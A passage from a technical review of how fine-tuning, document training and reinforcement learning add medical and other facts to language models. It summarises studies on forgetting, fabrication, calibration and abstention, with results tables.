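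Before each evaluation, they merged the checkpoint with its parent by interpolating between the two sets of weights, a common way to preserve the ability to follow instructions. Their results therefore describe the merged models rather than the checkpoints themselves. This may be why they saw a gradual rise in medical accuracy where Guo and colleagues saw an early drop.

Merging also repaired damage from the document training. Before merging, seven of the eight final models scored lower than their parents on school mathematics problems in German. Qwen3 4B fell from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging brought it back to 72.2%. Qwen3 8B fell from 78.8% to 72.0% and recovered only to 76.2%. Every merged model matched or exceeded its parent's average score on five general tests, so a developer who tested only the merged versions could conclude that the document training had done no damage.

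## Documents and questions compared and combined

The experiments on question tuning and on document training used different models, facts and amounts of text, so their results don't show which method is safer. In a fair test, models would be trained on the same facts both ways, with equal numbers of tokens, repetitions and weight updates, and then compared on how many new facts they learned and how many old answers they lost. No known study does all of this, but several do part of it.

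### The same facts by either route

In an early comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested training on documents but not question tuning. They argued from earlier research that instruction tuning alone could not add knowledge. They trained three models on Wikipedia articles about events in the United States in late 2023, after the models' training data ended, and asked 910 multiple-choice questions about those events.

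| Model | Before training | Trained on the articles | Trained on articles with ten paraphrases | Untrained, with document search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training also made the models worse at using search. Even after training on the paraphrases, Mistral scored 83.0% with search, down from 87.5% with search and no training. The other two models' scores fell similarly. The paraphrases gave the models both more text and more varied wording, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

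Two years later, some of the same researchers proposed instruction tuning as the better way to add facts. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to extract every fact from a set of documents, rewrite each one so that it names its subject, remove duplicates and write paraphrases. A template then supplies a prompt, which might be "Tell me a fact about dorvalimine" for the answer "Patients with severe renal impairment take 15 mg of dorvalimine a day."

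They compared this with training on the documents themselves, on 100 rephrasings of each document, and on text from EntiGraph, which writes new discussions of a document's contents. Document training had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, so those models then received general instruction tuning. The table gives the share of open questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly.

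| Training | Invented companies | Obscure Wikipedia facts | Questions that combine news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 13.2% | 22.4% |
| Documents | 4.2% | 40.5% | 45.0% |
| Rephrased documents | 17.7% | 49.2% | 41.2% |
| EntiGraph documents | 53.5% | 73.4% | 50.6% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8% | 76.8% | 56.5% |

The model learned more from instruction tuning in every case. The margin was wide when the facts were entirely new and narrow when they had probably appeared in its pretraining data.

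Knowledge-Instruct also appeared to do less damage to general performance. After training on the news articles, the Knowledge-Instruct model averaged 63.9% on nine general tests, compared with 61.0% for the parent model and 60.4% to 61.5% for the document-trained models. But most of those tests measure skills, and the results were different on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

| Training | TriviaQA | School mathematics |
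|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 77.6% |
| General instructions only | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| Documents | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Rephrased documents | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| EntiGraph documents | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 67.0% | 75.7% |

The Knowledge-Instruct model did slightly worse than the others on facts but better in mathematics. The timing of the general instructions may explain the mathematics result. Knowledge-Instruct mixed them with the new facts, while the document-trained models received them afterwards. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the mixing protected the model.

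The study did not match tokens, repetitions or updates. It also did not isolate the effect of the loss, because a Knowledge-Instruct dataset is close to a document split into single sentences, each with its subject restored, and some of the gain in recall probably comes from that layout. Nor were the trained models tested on a company that appeared in none of the documents. A model that has learned to supply a fact about any name in a prompt might well make up a fact about such a company.

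*DKL* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its method trains a base model on documents, using token embeddings from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It outperformed methods based on supervised fine-tuning while using substantially less synthetic data. In both studies the researchers' own method performed best, so neither ranking is well established.

### A small news corpus

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, compared existing methods instead. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and asked it 468 questions about them. Some training sets added paraphrases of the articles, some added rephrasings in three styles (simple, encyclopaedic and terse), and some added generated questions and answers. They applied the next-token loss to every token in every training set,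 so the study compares kinds of training text and includes no supervised fine-tuning in the usual sense.

Training on the articles alone improved accuracy modestly. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added more rephrasings, and adding question-answer text to the rephrasings raised it further, to within a few points of what the original model scored when given the right article. Text from a separate instruction-generating model barely helped, perhaps because the long articles left room for only one example in its prompt.

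To measure damage, Abonizio and colleagues averaged accuracy on seven control datasets of general knowledge, reading and common sense. A little training raised this average above the starting model's. They suspect that the scoring method gives higher scores to models not tuned for chat, and that brief next-token training made the model more like those models again. With more training tokens, the average generally fell, although it showed no clear trend for simple paraphrases. The instruction-generated text did the most damage. The rephrasings did about the same damage with and without question-answer text, so adding the questions improved recall without visibly increasing the damage.

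That result supports combining the two kinds of text. But GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the best-performing training questions, so the two sets may resemble each other. When Llama 2 wrote the training text itself, leaving out the questions reduced accuracy by less.

The researchers matched the number of passes through the data (two) and the number of rounds of rewriting, but not the number of tokens or updates. With a batch size of eight, training on the articles alone took about 30 updates in total, while adding 40 paraphrases of each would take about 1,200. No run repeated the original articles as often, so some of the benefit credited to varied wording could come from longer training.

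### What these averages miss

A benchmark average is a poor measure of lost answers. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of factual fine-tuning, uses a more careful version than most:

$$F = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \max(0,\; G_k^0 - G_k)$$

where $G_k^0$ and $G_k$ are the scores on benchmark $k$ before and after training. Because the formula ignores improvements, a gain in coding cannot hide a loss in mathematics. Within one benchmark, though, newly correct answers still cancel lost ones. Kaplan and colleagues avoid this by testing only facts that the parent model reliably knew, and none of the comparisons of routes above has done the same.

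*Autolearn* (2026) reports results for single questions after training on raw text and on question-answer pairs. On a question about keratin that the model already knew fairly well, it was correct 90% of the time after raw-text training and 78% after question-answer training. Question-answer training was better at teaching facts the model hadn't known, such as one about graphene. This pattern fits the idea that training on documents harms existing knowledge less but also teaches less, though a handful of questions can't establish it.

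### Facts that a model has stored but cannot produce

A developer can use both routes. If question tuning increases fabrication because the answers are new to the model, teaching it the facts through documents first should remove the cause. This works only if the model can produce those facts before question tuning starts.

A language model often can't answer questions about documents it has been trained on. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023 until it could predict every word of them almost perfectly. The 7-billion-parameter model still answered only 27.6% of questions about the films correctly, compared with 72.2% when it was given the article. The researchers call this the "perplexity curse".

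Part of the trouble is that documents can state a fact in a sentence that doesn't name its subject. In the article on the film *Oppenheimer*, the sentence that credits Jennifer Lame with the editing doesn't name the film. The last sentence of the dorvalimine passage likewise gives the renal dose without naming the drug. A model can learn to predict "15 mg" from the preceding sentences without ever linking the dose to the drug's name.

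Jiang and colleagues then varied when the model practised answering questions. The practice questions were about other films, so none revealed a test answer.

| Order of training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Documents only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Documents, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Documents and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
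| Practice questions first, then mixed with their documents, then the new documents | 48.1% | 62.7% |

The usual order, with documents first and questions afterwards, was the least effective of the table's three ways of using the questions. Practising on the questions alone before the new documents gave mixed results, with 28.6% for the smaller model and 49.7% for the larger. Practising first and then seeing the same questions alongside their documents seems to teach the model which links it will need, so it stores new facts in a usable form. Training on the documents also weakened the model's older knowledge. Its accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions released in 2019, fell as it came closer to reproducing the articles.

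An earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models* had found a larger gap with invented biographies. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in that study, models trained on biographies first and questions second correctly answered 9.7% of questions about people who had not appeared in the training questions, while models trained on a mixture of the two correctly answered 88.6%.

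Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in three existing models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about half of them, then tested it on questions about the other half. Models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than the others, although both kinds had learned the biographies and the training questions equally well.

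To find out where recall failed, they trained a simple classifier, $W$, to read answers from the model's internal state as it processed a question. They then applied the same classifier to its internal state as it processed the biography. The share of stored facts that the question failed to reach is

$$\mathrm{IFR} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(h^{\text{bio}}W) - \mathrm{Acc}(h^{\text{question}}W)}{\mathrm{Acc}(h^{\text{bio}}W)}$$

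where $h^{\text{bio}}$ and $h^{\text{question}}$ are the two internal states. If the classifier finds 80% of people's jobs from the biographies but only 20% from the questions, the ratio is 75%. It was high after two-stage training and low after mixed training. For people's jobs, the two internal states were similar enough to allow recall for 76% of people after mixed training but for only 20% after two-stage training.

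A question gives the person's name and the type of fact, but not the biography text that preceded the attribute. The model trained in two stages relied on all of that text to predict the attribute, while the model trained on the mixture relied more on the name and the type of fact.

The sentences in these biographies followed a fixed order, whereas real facts recur in many settings. Wang and colleagues' results with several biographies per person suggest that variety would narrow the gap. Still, a developer who has trained a model on a formulary and assumes that the facts in it are now known may be wrong about most of them. The usual test, asking the model, would still classify those facts as unknown when question tuning began.

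### Supplying the knowledge before teaching the skill

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, directly tested whether prior knowledge makes fine-tuning safer. Their three-step method, Prereq-Tune, puts knowledge and skill into separate LoRA adapters, which a developer can attach or remove.

1. Break the fine-tuning answers into short statements, paraphrase them, and train a *knowledge adapter* on them with the next-token loss.
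2. Freeze that adapter and train a *skill adapter* on the task itself, such as writing a biography on request.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use the original model with the skill adapter alone.

If $\theta_0$ stands for the parent model's weights, the two training stages are

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}}) \qquad \min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}})$$

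During the second stage, the model already has every fact that the target answers require. The skill adapter can therefore lower the loss by using those facts, without learning to guess.

For long answers, Liu and colleagues used only invented subjects, with five versions of the facts about each. One version might include only Avery Linwood's birth year, and another only the birthplace. The request was always the same, but the target biography contained only the facts in the knowledge adapter attached at the time. Memorising one biography would therefore not work, and the skill adapter had to learn to use whatever facts the attached knowledge adapter supplied.

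The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and tested it on real topics. The medical test asked for descriptions of 200 diseases and medicines. The first two columns give the share of claims that were correct, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets.

| Training | People | Medical subjects | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real data | 32.7% (20.8) | 69.9% (9.2) | 46.4% |
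| Fine-tuning on familiar subjects only | 41.2% (15.4) | 65.9% (8.1) | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the invented data, no first stage | 15.4% (20.6) | 64.4% (8.9) | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% (16.0) | 74.4% (9.1) | 47.9% |

The last two rows are the important comparison for long answers, because both models trained on the same invented subjects. The model that skipped the first stage wrote biographies in which about 85% of the claims were false, while the model that completed it was more accurate than one fine-tuned on real data. This is the best evidence that learning the facts beforehand removes much of the harm from fine-tuning on them.

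The medical gain over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller, at 4.4 points. That is roughly one fewer false claim in every two answers, with no loss of true claims. The gain on short questions was only 1.5 points, and that version of the method also trained on real data. Restricting training to familiar subjects lowered accuracy on medical subjects, so this is not a safe substitute.

Further tests support the explanation. Liu and colleagues gave two knowledge adapters conflicting facts about a new set of invented people. One person, for example, was an astrophysicist in one version and an architect in the other. With either adapter attached, the model gave that adapter's version about 95% of the time. The skill adapter had learned almost none of the facts it was trained on. On its own, it answered 4.0% of questions about them correctly, about the same as a model that had never seen them. After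 direct fine-tuning, the figure was 58.0%.

A version that taught the model to say "I don't know" improved only slightly on an existing method. It raised correct abstentions on unknown questions from 85.3% to 85.6% and cut mistaken abstentions on known ones from 35.5% to 33.6%.

The third step is a problem for a hospital because removing the knowledge adapter protects the parent model's memory by removing the new facts, including the dose of dorvalimine. Keeping the adapter would keep the dose, and the test with conflicting facts suggests that the skill adapter could use it. But Liu and colleagues did not measure how an attached knowledge adapter affects the parent model's recall of real facts it already knew. The experiments on document training suggest that it would lose some of them.

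Their first stage also made facts easier to retrieve than a textbook would. It used short statements and short passages about each subject, with 15 paraphrases of every statement. Training on ordinary documents before question tuning may therefore give much less protection.

### Memorising its own false answers

Many developers now add reinforcement learning after training on documents and questions. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, took six models through all three stages. They first trained the models on 10 million tokens from the articles and short books that Yang and colleagues used, with some general text as replay. They then fine-tuned the models on questions with worked explanations, and finally applied reinforcement learning on the same questions, rewarding correct final answers.

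After the first stage, the models could reproduce much more of the stories but answered no more questions correctly. Qwen3 14B's score for continuing a passage in the original words, measured by overlapping pairs of words, rose from 0.02 to 0.65, while its accuracy on questions about the stories went from 49.8% to 49.3%. The later stages therefore started with models that had stored the facts but mostly couldn't use them.

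In the third stage, a model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the reward depends only on the answer and its format, so reasoning that contains false claims can still be rewarded. For example, a model asked for the renal dose of dorvalimine might reason that dorvalimine is a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, and then correctly answer "15 mg". The reward makes the whole text more likely, including the false claim about diabetes. In the story experiments, when sampled reasoning led to correct answers, 44% to 55% of its sentences contained a false claim.

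To measure whether the models learned these claims, Atmakuru and Goyal turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false claim among the options. The memorisation score of a false claim $h$ is

$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j, h) \;-\; a(M_p, h)$$

where $M_p$ is the model just before the update that rewarded the claim, $M_T$ is the final model, and $a$ is 1 if a model chooses the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The score is positive if the model chooses the claim more often afterwards. For comparison, they did the same with false claims that the models made about questions outside the training set, which earned no reward.

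| Test | Rewarded false claims | Unrewarded false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, after all three stages | +5.7 points | +0.5 points |
| TriviaQA, reinforcement learning only | +4.0 points | −0.1 points |

The effect appeared in all six models and persisted through a second pass of training. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the effect by only half a point. In the TriviaQA test, the models memorised false claims just as strongly when they corrected themselves later in the same reasoning. They memorised the most from questions they rarely got right, probably because the algorithm gives a correct answer more weight when most attempts fail.

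Reinforcement learning also made the models less likely to reject these claims. When "None of the above" was the right choice, they chose it 7.2 points less often on average after this training. But their accuracy on unseen questions about the stories rose by an average of 8.9 points over two passes of reinforcement learning, so a developer who looked only at that score would think the adaptation had succeeded.

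The memorised claims are mostly fabrications, but a small check on TriviaQA suggests that training also makes the models less likely to choose true answers. In 39 of 200 sampled questions, the correct fact happened to be among the options. The models chose it 27 times before training and 15 times after one pass, while their choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14. Choosing from a list is easier than inventing a claim unprompted, so these figures don't show how often the errors would appear in ordinary use. However, the models also became much more likely to generate the rewarded claims.

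The study had no version of the story experiment without document training, so it can't show whether that stage made the later errors more or less common. It does show that final question accuracy is not enough to judge a multi-stage adaptation. A developer should probe the model after document training and also test it for false claims after reinforcement learning. Leaving out questions that the model almost never answers correctly might also help, since they did the most harm, but Atmakuru and Goyal did not try this.

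## Whether unfamiliar training facts make a model overconfident

Several experiments have measured confidence directly, and one found that familiar training data made a model more overconfident than unfamiliar data did. One might expect the opposite, because a model that learns from unfamiliar data to answer without knowing might also become too sure of its answers.

### Measuring overconfidence

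The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

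Suppose that a hospital puts the same ten questions about drug doses to a parent model and to two adapted versions of it. The parent answers five questions with 90% confidence and gets four right, and answers the other five with 60% confidence and gets three right. Its error is

$$0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points.

| Model | Five more confident answers | Five less confident answers | Accuracy | ECE |
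|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 90% confident, 4 right | 60% confident, 3 right | 70% | 5 points |
| Adapted model A | 70% confident, 3 right | 40% confident, 2 right | 50% | 5 points |
| Adapted model B | 100% confident, 4 right | 90% confident, 4 right | 80% | 15 points |

Model A is less accurate than its parent, but its confidence fell too, so it is no more overconfident. Model B is three times as overconfident as the parent, even though it is more accurate. We therefore can't infer anything about calibration from the fall in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found.

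A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that gave every answer 70% confidence and got 70% right would have an ECE of zero, but a doctor couldn't use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

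Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, from how often its repeated answers agree, or from a numerical rating it generates when prompted. These measures can differ widely for the same answer.

### Familiar data and rising confidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. They sorted the training questions into known and unknown with a version of the SliCK scheme from the 2024 experiment, then built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions from 5:0 to 0:5. They tested the resulting models on OpenBookQA and two other collections, one of science exam questions and one of mathematics problems.

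Accuracy followed no regular pattern across the six sets, but the more known questions a set contained, the more overconfident the model became on all three tests. Replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to make calibration worse.

The researchers also tracked accuracy and confidence during training. When the model was trained only on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% for both right and wrong answers. When the model was trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. At step 600, the AUROC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions and 0.77 for the one trained on known questions.

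The training loss may explain this. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 90%, training can reduce the loss on that question only by raising that probability. An increase to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The model learns no new science from this, but it may learn to give higher probabilities to whichever answer it ranks first, including on test questions it gets wrong.

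Wang and colleagues found the same trend in Llama 2 13B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and in Llama 3 when they trained all its weights instead of a LoRA adapter. This is a trend among fine-tuned models, so it shows only that training on unfamiliar questions caused less overconfidence than training on familiar ones. It doesn't show whether training on unfamiliar questions made the models better or worse calibrated than they were before fine-tuning.

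*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their parent models, but doesn't separate known training data from unknown. The models stated their confidence in their answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their Brier score was the average squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Fine-tuning generally made the score worse, by 14.7 points in one setting. Adjusting the learning rate according to the loss reduced that decline to 9.1 points. The Brier score also gets worse when accuracy falls, so these figures don't measure overconfidence alone.

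There is another reason the OpenBookQA result may not apply to specialist facts. The "unknown" questions there are ones the model gets wrong, often about everyday science, and practice on them can make it better at others, which is presumably why accuracy rose alongside confidence. Learning the dose of dorvalimine doesn't help a model with the dose of an unrelated drug, so training on specialist facts could raise confidence without raising accuracy.

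### Restraining confidence where the model already knows

Deleting known questions might seem the obvious remedy. Wang and colleagues tried it, and the results were inconsistent: removing a quarter of them improved calibration on the science exam questions but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the data and changes the loss for the known part:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, I\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$$

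The switch $I$ is 1 if the model's current loss on an example is at most a threshold $t$, which indicates that the model knows the answer, and 0 otherwise. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ discourages extreme confidence, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. One version is label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the right token to all the others, so that near-certainty no longer gives the lowest loss. Another rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely.

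Training proceeds in three steps:

1. The model trains briefly on the task to pick up its style, because an unfamiliar format would otherwise raise the loss on facts the model knows.
2. The method tests the model on a separate set of examples and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. It repeats this as training continues, for instance after every epoch.
3. For each training example, it compares the current loss with the threshold and applies the extra term only to the known ones.

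An unknown fact can therefore become "known" partway through training, and the method then starts to restrain the model's confidence in it. On OpenBookQA, label smoothing used this way cut the ECE from 11.2 to 2.5 points, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the same term to all examples or to randomly chosen ones.

Wang and colleagues used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They removed the options and trained Llama 3 8B to write out the correct answer, which makes the task much more like giving a dose from memory. Calibration again worsened as the share of known questions rose.

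They then took models trained on the full mix of MedMCQA questions and tested them on other subjects, including health and law.

| Training on MedMCQA | Health: ECE | Health: accuracy | Law: ECE | Law: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.5 | 59.2% | 22.6 | 48.2% |
| Ordinary, then temperature scaling | 36.8 | 59.2% | 34.2 | 48.2% |
| CogCalib, rewarding spread-out probabilities | 9.4 | 60.5% | 17.0 | 48.7% |

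Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The researchers chose the constant using MedMCQA, and applying it more than doubled the error on health questions. A developer who corrects confidence after training should fit the correction on the kind of question users will ask.

The sorting was also less reliable on MedMCQA. Classifying examples as known or unknown by their loss gave the same result as repeated sampling in 83.7% of cases, compared with 99.4% on OpenBookQA.

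Fine-tuning can even improve calibration if it teaches the model to state its confidence accurately. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state how sure it was of its answers to general-knowledge, mathematics and trivia questions. After this training, its stated confidence became more accurate on medical and legal tests that were not used in training.

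### A medical model and its parent

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. They built two tests from terms in patient records. In the first, the model had to choose the right definition of a term from five options. In the second, it saw a term in context and had to decide whether it was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. Half of the terms in the second test were jargon, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

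| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The difference on recognising jargon is too large to be chance, but the difference on definitions could be, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap. UltraMedical was also more overconfident than its parent model on both tests, as its high-confidence answers were less accurate.

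In the second test, UltraMedical alone was wrong about 368 terms, and in 367 of these cases it took an ordinary word for jargon. For example, it counted "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon when they appeared in a patient's notes. The parent alone was wrong about 197 terms, and in 196 of them it missed real jargon.

UltraMedical also assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than its parent did. On the questions that only one of the two models got wrong, the raw scores of the two options differed by an average of 3.04 when UltraMedical was wrong and 1.64 when its parent was. With two options, a difference of $d$ corresponds to a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-d})$, which gives 95% and 84%.

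This kind of bias doesn't look like a loss of medical knowledge. Keng and Sun measured how much each attention head and feed-forward layer contributed directly to the answers, and found that UltraMedical and its parent relied largely on the same ones. They then trained a new weight for each component without changing the rest of the model. This nearly switched off two components that favoured the "jargon" answer and raised UltraMedical's accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered the parent's accuracy by one point.

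The comparison can't show that unfamiliar facts caused the overconfidence. UltraMedical differs from its parent model in both training data and method, and Keng and Sun say they cannot separate the effects. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use. Recognising jargon is also an odd task for a medical model, because training on a lot of medical text may make it worse at judging what laypeople find difficult.

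### Models that answer questions about medical images

Vision-language models take an image and a question, such as an X-ray and "Is the heart enlarged?" *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked four such models to answer 1,179 closed questions about medical images and state their confidence.

| Model | Kind | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | Medical | 44.3 points | 49.5% |
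| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | General | 32.7 points | 56.4% |
| Molmo 7B | General | 27.7 points | 51.9% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, reinforcement learning | 25.6 points | 49.6% |

Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may damage calibration. LLaVA-Med's results fit that idea, but it wasn't adapted from either of the general models tested, and the best-calibrated of the four models is also medical. Differences in how the models were adapted, or in their accuracy, could explain the ranking.

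General models are overconfident about medical images even without medical tuning. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight of them, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and measured confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL 8B was 94.3% confident and 60.5% accurate. Larger models were no better calibrated, and the gap was wider for open questions than for closed ones. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) also found overconfidence in both general and medically tuned models, using text-only tests. Overconfidence in a medical model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its medical training unless someone has also tested its parent model.

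Much of this can be corrected. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from a model's confidence to its accuracy on labelled examples. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence on open questions from 0.419 to 0.042. But the correction doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one stays above it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained small adapters to improve stated confidence in a medical model, MedGemma 4B, and a general one. On the hardest test, where the original models got only 20–24% of the questions right, no method based on stated confidence could reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

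### Why both results can be true

Wang and colleagues varied the share of unfamiliar data among fine-tuned models, while Keng and Sun compared a single fine-tuned model with its parent, so their findings answer different questions. UltraMedical's overconfidence is what we would expect from the OpenBookQA experiment if its training data was mostly familiar to Llama 3.1. This is plausible because general models are trained on a great deal of medical text, but the share of UltraMedical's data that was familiar has not been established.

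Overconfidence may also depend on the stage of training. Zucchet and colleagues' model became overconfident about unseen people only once it began to learn facts about individuals. A model trained on unfamiliar doses might likewise assign cautious probabilities at first and become overconfident after memorising them. Tracking calibration until the model has learned every new fact would test this.

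The form of the answer also affects what calibration means. A model answering a multiple-choice question can only spread its probability over the options given, whereas a model writing freely can invent a dose. Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" shows how a fabricated answer can be perfectly calibrated. If a model answers "20 mg" with 60% confidence for every drug it doesn't recognise, and 60% of those drugs do have that dose, its ECE on them is zero, but a reader who sees only "20 mg" can't tell that the model is guessing.

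If a developer filters unfamiliar claims out of the training data, Becker and colleagues' experiments suggest that the model will decline more questions. But the filter keeps the familiar material, which raised confidence most on OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, so the model may be too confident in the answers it still gives. The developer would need to test the model's calibration as well as count its refusals.

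### Declining to answer medical questions

Good calibration doesn't ensure that a model abstains when it should. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five general models on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, with an average stated confidence of 80.9% and an accuracy of 82.8%. The researchers then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time. Rates across the five models ranged from 15.6% for Llama 3 8B to 38.2% for GPT-4o.

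Llama 3 stated far more confidence than its answer probabilities supported. On the changed questions, its stated confidence averaged 97.0%, but the probability of its chosen option averaged 28.0%, barely above the 25% that an even split among four options would give.

The test is somewhat artificial because the questions still contained all the clinical details and only the right answer was missing, so "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. Some models may have picked the closest remaining answer.

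In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini delete the most important clue, such as a test result, from each exam question. They also added an option to abstain. Human annotators checked 49 of the altered questions and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models in this check abstained on five of the 38, or 13%. They also abstained on two questions that a clinician could have answered.

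The same study tested MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, alongside the general model. The table gives results on the MedQA exam questions, answered without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Result | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, original questions | 38.7% | 52.6% |
| Right, clue removed and abstention allowed | 31.6% | 40.9% |
| Abstained, clue removed | 2.4% | 1.0% |
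| Wrong, clue removed | 66.0% | 58.2% |

When a clue was missing, MedGemma abstained less often than Gemma in all eight combinations of exam, examples and reasoning. The difference here is small in absolute terms, since MedGemma abstained on about seven of roughly 705 questions and Gemma on 17. The prompt also discouraged both models from abstaining, because it stated that one option was correct and asked for their best effort. MedGemma still gave fewer wrong answers than Gemma, because it could work out more of the questions from the remaining clues.

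## Medical models compared with their parent models

A medical model can be worse than the best general model of its day and still be better than the model it came from. To judge what medical training did, researchers have to compare the model with its parent on the same questions, using a prompt that suits each model. They also have to count the correct answers lost in training separately from those gained, as Öncel and colleagues did with questions about news.

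### One parent and five medical versions

Agha and Anwar (2026), in *Small aggregate accuracy changes conceal substantial item-level correctness turnover after fine-tuning*, made such a count for medicine. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, in five ways on medical questions and cases. They then gave the parent model and all five versions the same 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a hard medical exam with ten options per question. The models had no documents to consult.

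Let $P$ be the set of questions that the parent gets right, $F$ the set that a fine-tuned version gets right, and $N$ the number of questions. Agha and Anwar computed

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|P \cap F|}{|P|} \qquad \text{acquisition} = \frac{|F \setminus P|}{N - |P|} \qquad \text{turnover} = \frac{|P \setminus F| + |F \setminus P|}{N}$$

Retention is the share of questions the parent answered correctly that the medical model also answers correctly. Acquisition is the share of questions the parent got wrong that the medical model gets right. Turnover is the share of all questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. The parent answered 1,072 questions (43.8%) correctly.

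| Version | Training answers | Accuracy | Lost | Gained | Retention | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short reasoning, with some sources repeated up to eight times | 26.9% | 566 | 153 | 47.2% | 29.3% |
| B | Long reasoning, about 74% written by the parent and 26% from clinical cases | 41.7% | 216 | 165 | 79.9% | 15.6% |
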